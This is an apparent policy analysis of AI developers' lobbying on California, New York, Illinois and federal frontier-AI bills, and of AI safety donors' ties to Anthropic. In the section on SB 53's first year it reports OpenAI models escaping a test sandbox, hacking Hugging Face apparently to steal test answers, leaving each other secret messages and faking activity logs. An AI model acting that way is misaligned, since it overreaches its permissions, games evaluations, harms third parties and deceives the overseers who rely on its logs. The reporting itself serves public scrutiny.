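When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it took no account of whether a company used its AI in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

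Newsom's objection to cost thresholds was reasonable. If the price of computing power halved, a $100 million training run would cost $50 million and fall outside the law, even though the model would be just as dangerous. But this is an argument for covering more models, which would have bound more companies. It would be strange for the trade groups to cite it in support of their view that the state should leave model development alone.

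He also rejected OpenAI's main argument. Legal Dive quotes him writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided it rested on evidence and science. The companies got the veto they wanted, but his stated reasons don't show that their lobbying caused it. He may have acted on unstated reasons, such as the opposition of senior Democrats or concern for an industry that pays a lot of tax in California.

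Wiener responded that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". SB 53, which Newsom signed the following year, left out the duty of care, the audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models.

### New York's rewritten law

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path, but the governor rewrote the bill instead of vetoing it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

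The AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta helped found, campaigned against the bill. Anthropic took no formal position, but its co-founder Jack Clark called the bill too broad and worried that a company could face a multi-million-dollar fine for a minor technical violation. Alex Bores, the bill's main author in the Assembly, replied that the bill applied only to the largest developers and that courts would not impose the maximum fine for a trivial mistake.

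Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of it with text modelled on California's SB 53. The agreement removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and created an office to oversee developers.

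OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result, while repeating that they wanted a federal law. This was a considerable change for OpenAI, which had told Wiener in 2024 that rules on frontier models should come from the federal government and now supported a state law. Congress had still not acted, and New York had added to the patchwork of state laws that OpenAI had warned about. The main difference was that New York's law required much less than Wiener's bill, so the content of a bill seems to have mattered more to OpenAI than which government passed it.

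OpenAI accepted state transparency rules after rejecting a state duty of care. It could argue that two matching state laws are not a patchwork, because a company can prepare one set of documents for both. It may also have decided that some state regulation was now unavoidable.

### Liability and audits in Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed openly about liability in Illinois. SB 3444, introduced in 2026, would have protected a frontier developer from lawsuits over catastrophes that its model helped to cause, if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. *Wired* reported in April that OpenAI had testified for the bill and that Anthropic opposed it.

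The exemption would have been valuable because negligence is much easier to prove than recklessness. Suppose a company skipped a test that most competent developers would have run, and someone used its model in an attack that caused $2 billion in damage. Under ordinary negligence law, victims could argue that the company should have run the test. Under SB 3444, they would have had to show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. In return for the exemption, the company would have had to publish documents that large developers mostly published already.

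OpenAI's support for this bill is the clearest case of a developer supporting a bill that would bind it less. The bill would have removed a duty that companies may already owe under ordinary negligence law. OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while avoiding a patchwork of state rules. A supporter could add that unlimited liability might stop companies from releasing useful models.

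SB 315, the Illinois bill that became law in July, added annual independent audits to the transparency duties. Requiring audits tests a company's willingness to be bound more than requiring published plans does, because an outsider decides whether the company has kept its promises. Anthropic asked for independent evaluation of dangerous models, also in July. However, audits cost a large developer little compared with a training run, and the law does not let an auditor block a release, so it offers no evidence about whether developers would accept an outside veto over their models.

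### The push to override the states

Companies that disliked state laws could also ask Congress to preempt them. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government shield developers from state rules if they voluntarily cooperated with it. That June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were pressing for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium included no federal safety duties. Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt and called for a federal transparency standard. The Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously.

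President Trump then tried to discourage the states himself with a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge their AI laws in court. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

In June 2026 members of Congress began to offer federal duties in exchange for preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The largest developers would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions, consumer advocates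 and other House Democrats objected to the freeze. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

On paper, that draft was stricter than Illinois's law, which requires one audit a year, and it would have applied nationwide. But it would also have prevented states from going further for three years, a long time in AI, and Congress might not have strengthened the federal rules in that time. A developer that expected states to pass liability laws could reasonably have preferred the audits to those laws.

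Obernolte introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Like SB 315, it would not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

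Senators discussed a considerably stricter bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, allow companies to challenge those decisions in federal court, and override state AI laws. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests.

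Combining federal preemption with a duty of care would test OpenAI's 2024 objection to California's duty of care, which was mainly that the rule came from a state. The objection will look sincere if OpenAI backs a strong federal duty, and more like a way to avoid being bound if it lobbies to keep the preemption and weaken the duty. For now the states are continuing with their own laws, and New York had opened registration for developers under the RAISE Act by November.

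### Which bills developers opposed

The table lists the main bills and what the developers did about each. It includes two measures that would have reduced developers' legal duties, because supporting those is also evidence of how developers view binding rules.

| Bill | Main effect | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Duty of care, audits and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic won amendments, then cautiously favoured it; xAI's Musk supported it |
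| Federal moratorium, 2025 | No state AI laws for ten years and no federal duties in return | Google and Meta reportedly lobbied for it; Anthropic opposed it |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Transparency | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | Transparency and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Meta's industry group campaigned against it; Anthropic's Clark criticised it |
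| New York RAISE Act, as rewritten | Transparency | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Protection from liability for catastrophes | OpenAI supported it; Anthropic opposed it |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Transparency and annual audits | Anthropic called for independent evaluation in the month it became law |

Developers most consistently resisted bills that could make them pay for a catastrophe or stop them from releasing a model. Large penalties also made opposition more likely. Developers put up much less resistance to bills that mainly required them to publish plans and report incidents, and two developers welcomed one of these bills. This fits the prediction that companies will accept rules they already meet.

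Anthropic is a partial exception. In 2024 it accepted that developers should be liable if a catastrophe occurred, when most of the industry was fighting such liability, and in 2026 it opposed the liability shield that OpenAI preferred. But it too objected to penalties before any harm occurred, and it criticised a broad state bill with large fines. Anthropic has accepted more regulation than OpenAI, but both companies prefer lighter penalties and more freedom to choose their own precautions.

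The strictest bill, SB 1047, came first, so it is hard to separate OpenAI's response to a bill's strictness from the effect of timing. By the time OpenAI welcomed New York's law, the public was more worried about AI, two states had shown that they would legislate, and OpenAI's staff wanted it to cooperate. OpenAI might therefore have been more favorable to SB 1047 in 2026 than it was in 2024, though its support for SB 3444 suggests that its view of liability had not softened much.

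The main practical lesson for donors is that developers had a bill to negotiate over only because outside organisations proposed SB 1047. Developers amended, opposed or endorsed it, but none offered a comparably strict bill of its own.

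## Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 as a test

Independent donors could leave more of the campaigning to developers if some developer would support rules that hurt its own business. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in September 2025 looks like an example, since no other large AI company had backed the bill, according to KQED. The strength of this evidence depends on what the law required of Anthropic and what Anthropic risked by supporting it.

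### What the law requires

Most of SB 53's duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires each of them to:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it
- publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model
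- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
- report any "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company

The framework must cover ten topics, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it uses outside assessors. The law sets no standard for the answers, so a company that seldom uses outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

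The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if someone dies or is injured. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The only other category is a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

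SB 53 gives whistleblowers strong protection, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Once such an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way otherwise. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts.

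Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, each penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

### From the veto to the final bill

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended a policy of "trust but verify", under which companies would design their own safety practices but would have to disclose them and let outsiders check the results.

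The recommendations mostly resembled the policies Newsom had just vetoed, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, except that the report barely discussed legal liability. (Cuéllar later joined Anthropic, which is a reason to read the report carefully but not evidence that it favoured the company.)

The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May. In July, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he would add transparency duties based on the experts' report. He did not bring back SB 1047's duty of care, so he had made the largest concession before legislators began bargaining over the new text.

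They then weakened it further. The table shows the main changes listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Version that Anthropic endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
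| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summary to the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from a state agency |

The committee wrote that legislators had made these changes to address opponents' concerns. Removing protection for contractors mattered because companies often hire outsiders to test their models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualified for protection. Transformer pointed out that without audits, the state would learn of most violations only if an employee chose to report them.

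### Where the companies stood

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last amendments, so it knew almost exactly what it was supporting. By then the bill no longer required audits. The Assembly passed it on 12 September, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

Anthropic (2025) wrote that frontier AI safety was "best addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations", but it backed the state bill because "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington". It preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Its main argument was that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

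Anthropic also suggested that developers give more detail about their tests and that regulators have the power to update the rules, a power legislators had just taken from the Attorney General. It did not ask legislators to restore the audits.

By contrast, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had asked Newsom on 11 August to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already said it would sign the code and was voluntarily letting a federal centre test its models. If Newsom had agreed, California's rules might have added almost nothing to OpenAI's existing commitments.

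The letter had a reasonable aim, since preparing the same document in different formats for two governments wastes time. But a company can sign a code without obeying it, and California could not have enforced either arrangement. The European code also doesn't require companies to publish their frameworks in full. SB 53 handles duplication more carefully, by letting the state accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own only if they are at least roughly as strict.

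Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI's interest in federal leadership was disingenuous because it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected the company just wanted fewer bills.

OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear among the bill's registered supporters or opponents. But OpenAI lobbied against it, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta launched a super PAC that August to influence California's elections.

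Trade associations did most of the public arguing over SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, and thought $1 million was too much for a paperwork error. They also worried that hackers or foreign governments could steal the risk summaries that companies sent to the state.

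They had a stronger point about small companies. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that a company can build a powerful model without huge revenue, and Newsom's experts had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. But like Newsom's objection to SB 1047, this point supports covering more companies rather than lightening the duties.

### When support is costly

An endorsement is better evidence of a company's willingness to be bound when the law would hurt the company. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company would accept rules that hurt it. Such a company might endorse an easy law 90% of the time, while a purely self-interested company that already complied might endorse it 60% of the time. An endorsement should therefore raise the observer's estimate only to 60%. If the law were expensive to comply with, and the two kinds of company would endorse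 it 70% and 10% of the time, an endorsement should raise the estimate to about 88%.

Support is costly when these conditions hold:

- The rule demands more than the company already does.
- Passage is in doubt, so the company's support could make a difference.
- The company spends money or goodwill on its support.
- Rivals do not bear more of the burden.

In the earlier formula, *R* + *S* > *C*, a demanding rule makes the company's own cost *C* large, and a burden shared evenly with rivals keeps its gain over them, *R*, small. The other conditions concern the act of supporting the rule, because a company risks little by praising an expensive bill that is bound to pass or fail.

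| Condition | Did SB 53 meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demands more than Anthropic already did | Slightly | It added penalties and reports to the state, but Anthropic already published a framework |
| Passage in doubt | Partly | Legislators strongly supported it, but Newsom might have vetoed it |
| Anthropic spent money or goodwill | Partly | It broke with other developers and angered the White House |
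| Rivals did not bear more of the burden | Partly | Small rivals were exempt, but less open large ones had more to change |

Anthropic largely conceded the point about existing practice, writing that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". But the penalties were new, and Anthropic could owe $10 million if it violated its framework in ten separate ways.

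Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, put the chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of September at roughly 75%. An endorsement could still have helped, and Newsom probably found it easier to sign a bill that a leading developer supported, though nobody can say whether it changed his decision.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in a public statement and a letter to legislators, which cost little money. But the endorsement lost Anthropic goodwill at the White House, where David Sacks publicly attacked the company over state regulation the following month. Anthropic may not have expected the attack, though it knew that the administration disliked state AI laws.

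SB 53 gave Anthropic little advantage over OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, because they had already adopted similar approaches. Meta, the main developer that had not signed the European code, may have had more to do to comply. The law's main duties did not apply to start-ups.

SB 53 did not fully meet any of the four conditions, so the endorsement is weak evidence that Anthropic would support a rule that seriously hurt it.

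### Existing practice or a real constraint

Sceptics can cite Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill with two other advocacy groups, Encode and Economic Security California Action. It told legislators that the duties were minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The sponsors had an obvious reason to make the bill sound easy to comply with, but Brookings also concluded that much of the law made existing practices mandatory. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) said that the state had "no systematic way to verify compliance".

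Defenders answer that a company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. This is a good argument for the duty to publish, which companies can no longer drop, but a weaker one for the contents of the frameworks, which they can still change. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes them with a justification, so the law can expose weakened promises but does little to prevent them.

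The defenders' better argument is the comparison with Anthropic's peers. OpenAI and Google also had frameworks, so SB 53 should have been easy for them to comply with too. If ease of compliance fully explained Anthropic's support, they should have supported the bill as well. One possible reason for the difference is that a mild law in one state may inspire stricter ones elsewhere, as happened when New York adopted similar duties and Illinois went on to require audits. Anthropic accepted this risk, while OpenAI tried to avoid it. The endorsement therefore gives donors better evidence of how Anthropic differs from OpenAI than of how much regulation Anthropic would accept.

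### The law's first year

Anthropic published its SB 53 compliance plan on 19 December 2025, before any other major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

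The hearing concerned the first serious test of the law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. According to Mission Local, a state official told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

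Nobody had died or been injured, which ruled out most of the law's categories. The category for deceptive models is more debatable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law exempts deception during tests designed to elicit deception, but this was a test of hacking, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI should have reported it. The state would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

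Without a required audit, METR and Redwood Research could study the incident only because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The audits that legislators cut from SB 53 would not have begun until 2030. SB 1047's annual audits might have helped, and Wiener believes that bill would have covered the incident.

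California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. As of September, Mission Local had reported no penalty. Enforcement will depend partly on funding. The state's Department of Justice had told legislators that it would need about $2 million a year and eight staff. The state will publish its first summary of incidents and whistleblower reports after 1 January 2027, and the law requires it to leave out names.

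Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policies, and thinks California must make sure it hears about enough serious incidents. By that measure, the law failed its first big test. The public learned about the hack because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to talk about it.

The hack also changed OpenAI's position. On 21 August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for attempts to breach another company's security (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One expert told Fortune that the change could protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI also backed four other California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for auditors (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew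 of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

### Whether Anthropic has backed anything stricter

Anthropic later went well beyond SB 53, asking for independent evaluation and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Its stance on actual bills has been less consistent.

A Massachusetts proposal is the best evidence in its favour. It would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, compared with annual audits in Illinois. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with the other companies over the proposal. If Anthropic supported it, as the split suggests, it backed a requirement beyond publishing its own account of its safety work, against the wishes of its largest competitors. That would be closer to costly support than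 its endorsement of SB 53 was.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately to members of Congress suggests the opposite. *Politico* published the draft on 16 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that it would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. SB 53 uses the same numbers to define a catastrophic risk, but the risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Imminence is much harder to prove. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon might be extremely dangerous for months before anyone could show that an attack was about to happen.

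Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before Congress. He thought the draft might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law, and that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company had written the draft because policymakers wanted to see its proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to become law. Mowshowitz (2026) accepted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft need not contain everything its author wants, but objected to Anthropic offering Congress such a weak starting point. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026,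 *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Outside advocates had enough influence to make Anthropic reconsider, but they could object only because someone leaked the draft.

By early December, Bonta and a state senator had introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently published an essay on pacing frontier AI, but Cimino said the company was still working out whether such ideas could become policy. Anthropic would give up far more by supporting a limit on how fast it can develop its own models than it did by supporting SB 53.

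## How independent the independent donors are

Donors outside Anthropic would probably have to pay for a campaign to limit how fast it develops its models. But several of the largest donors to AI safety helped finance Anthropic, or have former colleagues and relatives there. Anthropic's founders and staff have also promised to give away so much that their money could soon outweigh everyone else's.

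### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky held the seat until 2021 (Fortune, 2025). The money was a gift, so it gave Open Philanthropy influence over OpenAI but no shares in it.

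Donors also have financial ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz was one of its earliest investors and a board observer, who could attend board meetings but not vote. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500 million, and after FTX collapsed, selling its stake raised $884 million towards repaying customers. These investors also paid for AI safety work, and they backed Anthropic partly because its founders had left OpenAI over safety.

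Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the newspaper published a statement from Moskovitz that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". Tallinn expressed doubts earlier, telling Semafor in 2023 that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that creating another developer was also a kind of proliferation.

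The personal ties are just as close. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. He led the February 2026 revision of its safety framework, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Muehlhauser disclosed in 2023 that he had a seat on Anthropic's board. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also has links to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that the OpenAI Foundation had hired one of Coefficient's staff to lead work on AI and disease.

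### What Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The value of these pledges has roughly tripled in nine months. Early in 2026, Transformer put it at $37.8 billion, using Forbes' estimates of the founders' holdings. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price. At November's offer price of $83 a share, the pledges were worth $112 billion.

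Employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they give. It has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. The table values all of these shares at $87.64 each, the closing price on 23 November. It uses figures from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) and Sataua's count of the founders' shares.

| Source of money | Approximate value | How firm it is |
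|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $119 billion | Not legally binding; recipients undecided |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares but set no timetable for giving |
| Company match for staff gifts | $49 billion | Based on an estimate by TechCrunch |
| Staff pledges | $21 billion | Based on an estimate by TechCrunch |

These values depend on a volatile share price. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price but closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). At the lower value, every sum in the table would shrink by more than a third. Most staff cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027.

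A small part of this money would be enough to change who funds AI safety. One percent of the staff pledges and company match would be about $700 million, compared with the roughly $400 million that Coefficient gave for AI safety in 2025. The Next Web also pointed out that if AI shares fell, the budget for examining AI companies would fall with them, perhaps just when the companies were cutting corners.

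Much of this money may also be unsuitable for lobbying. Some employees will use donor-advised funds like Dickens's, which can pay for charities' research but not for a 501(c)(4) group's lobbying. Transformer expected organisations such as PauseAI and MIRI to receive little of the money because they want to stop what Anthropic is doing.

The founders can give away nearly all their shares without giving up control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses most of the board. According to Sataua, a founder can stay in the controlling company after giving away 98% of their shares. That founder would have much less money at stake in a new law, but would still help run a company that had to obey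 it.

### How these ties could affect advocacy

The simplest worry is that a strict law would reduce the value of a donor's shares. Suppose a nonprofit plans to give away its $4 billion of Anthropic stock, and a licensing law would cut the stock's value by 5%, or $200 million. If a $4 million campaign made the law ten percentage points more likely to pass, funding it would cost the nonprofit $4 million plus an expected $20 million in lost grants.

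Moving shares to a nonprofit, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, does not remove this cost. It may even make the cost easier to take seriously, because a trustee could justify turning the campaign down by saying that the $20 million would buy malaria nets. But someone who thought the law would noticeably reduce the risk of human extinction would consider $20 million a small amount to give up. The shares are most likely to influence donors who already doubt the law.

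Grantees may also hold back to avoid offending a funder. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, estimated in early 2025 that many AI safety organisations got around 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The director of such an organisation could decide, without being asked, not to publish a harsh report on Anthropic, and outsiders would never know. Responding to this kind of suspicion in 2024, Muehlhauser said that several grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies and that he wished they did it more often. One critic replied that grantees who publicly criticised Moskovitz or Good Ventures might lose funding, and that criticising Open Philanthropy itself was much less risky. The critic was guessing, but Muehlhauser's examples could not rule out this kind of self-censorship.

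Friendships and shared experience can also affect which policies seem reasonable, and selling shares would not change that. Transformer reported that Karnofsky has argued for safety measures that companies can adopt without slowing down. Grantmakers whose friends work at Anthropic may hear that argument often and come to see audits as practical and a pause as naive. They could be right, and they might have reached the same view without those friendships. Open Philanthropy was already cautious about advocacy in 2020, the year before Anthropic was founded.

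### Good Ventures' limits

Donors also worry about their reputations, which can restrict a campaign for reasons unrelated to AI companies. Good Ventures had reservations about some right-of-centre advocacy, and by early 2025 it had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks. It had also dropped MIRI and other groups associated with the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with clear reasoning and AI risk.

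Muehlhauser thought this did little harm to right-of-centre work. His team had searched for such projects for years, and other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but few proposals seemed good enough. He said Good Ventures still paid for plenty of work with Republicans, including the Horizon fellowships in Congress.

Critics replied that those other donors turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. People who expected a refusal might also never start a conservative group, so Good Ventures' reluctance could partly explain the shortage of proposals. One critic guessed that Good Ventures supplied 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, especially for AI governance, and the critic conceded that the share might be much lower there.

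Coefficient has given some evidence that Good Ventures' limits matter. It estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to other donors typically do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants, because they include work that Good Ventures is badly placed to fund.

The limits matter most when Republicans control Congress, because a bill needs their votes. Public First Action has since started its $15 million project to win over conservatives. Anthropic is one of the group's largest known donors, so an AI developer may now be helping to fill a gap that an outside donor left.

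### Have the donors funded Anthropic's opponents?

A donor's ties to Anthropic matter less if the donor still funds groups that ask for rules Anthropic opposes or wants to weaken. One test of a donor's independence is therefore whether its grantees include such groups. The table applies this test to Coefficient, including its years as Open Philanthropy, and to Tallinn, who gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

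| Group | Where it went further than Anthropic | Did these donors fund it? |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsored SB 1047, which Anthropic wanted weakened | Open Philanthropy had funded its sister charity |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Called SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, inadequate as a federal standard | Open Philanthropy funded it |
| Center for AI Policy | Asked Congress for the power to block models, long before Anthropic did | Open Philanthropy refused |
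| MIRI | Wants governments to be able to ban frontier projects | Good Ventures stopped; Tallinn's fund offered to match gifts |
| PauseAI US | Wants to halt frontier development | Open Philanthropy did not; Tallinn's fund once did |

Tallinn is clearly independent of Anthropic, even though he invested in it. His fund has supported groups whose success could destroy much of the company's value, so a financial tie evidently does not stop a donor from opposing the company.

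The evidence on Coefficient is mixed. It has supported groups that wanted somewhat stricter rules than Anthropic did, but it made the grants to the Center for AI Safety before SB 1047 existed, so they don't prove that it would knowingly have paid to campaign for the bill. It did not fund the groups in the table that wanted a halt or a government veto over new models. Elmore suspects that Coefficient was protecting Anthropic. That would explain these refusals, but so would Coefficient's long-standing caution about advocacy and, for the Center for AI Policy, the group's management problems.

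Telling the explanations apart requires a case in which caution and Anthropic's interests would lead to different choices. Anthropic's leaked draft bill comes close, because critics could attack it without starting a new campaign or making a radical demand. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, attacked the draft as far too weak even though Coefficient is the site's main donor. This is good evidence that Coefficient's funding does not prevent criticism of Anthropic, though publishing an article is different from lobbying for a rival bill.

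The wider AI safety movement has not stayed loyal to Anthropic. On the day the company went public, more than 100 people, including a researcher who had resigned in September, protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now helps set safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". But these are activists and researchers, and their views do not show what large donors would pay for.

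Berger told Semafor that he did not think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as other players, and he has denied that it is in effect Anthropic's foundation. Coefficient has admitted that it supplies too large a share of AI safety funding, and has asked new donors to "correct our blind spots". According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Berger does not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as new money arrives. New donors would make grantees less dependent on Coefficient, but if most of those donors work at Anthropic, they will share many of Coefficient's blind spots.

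### What disclosure could settle

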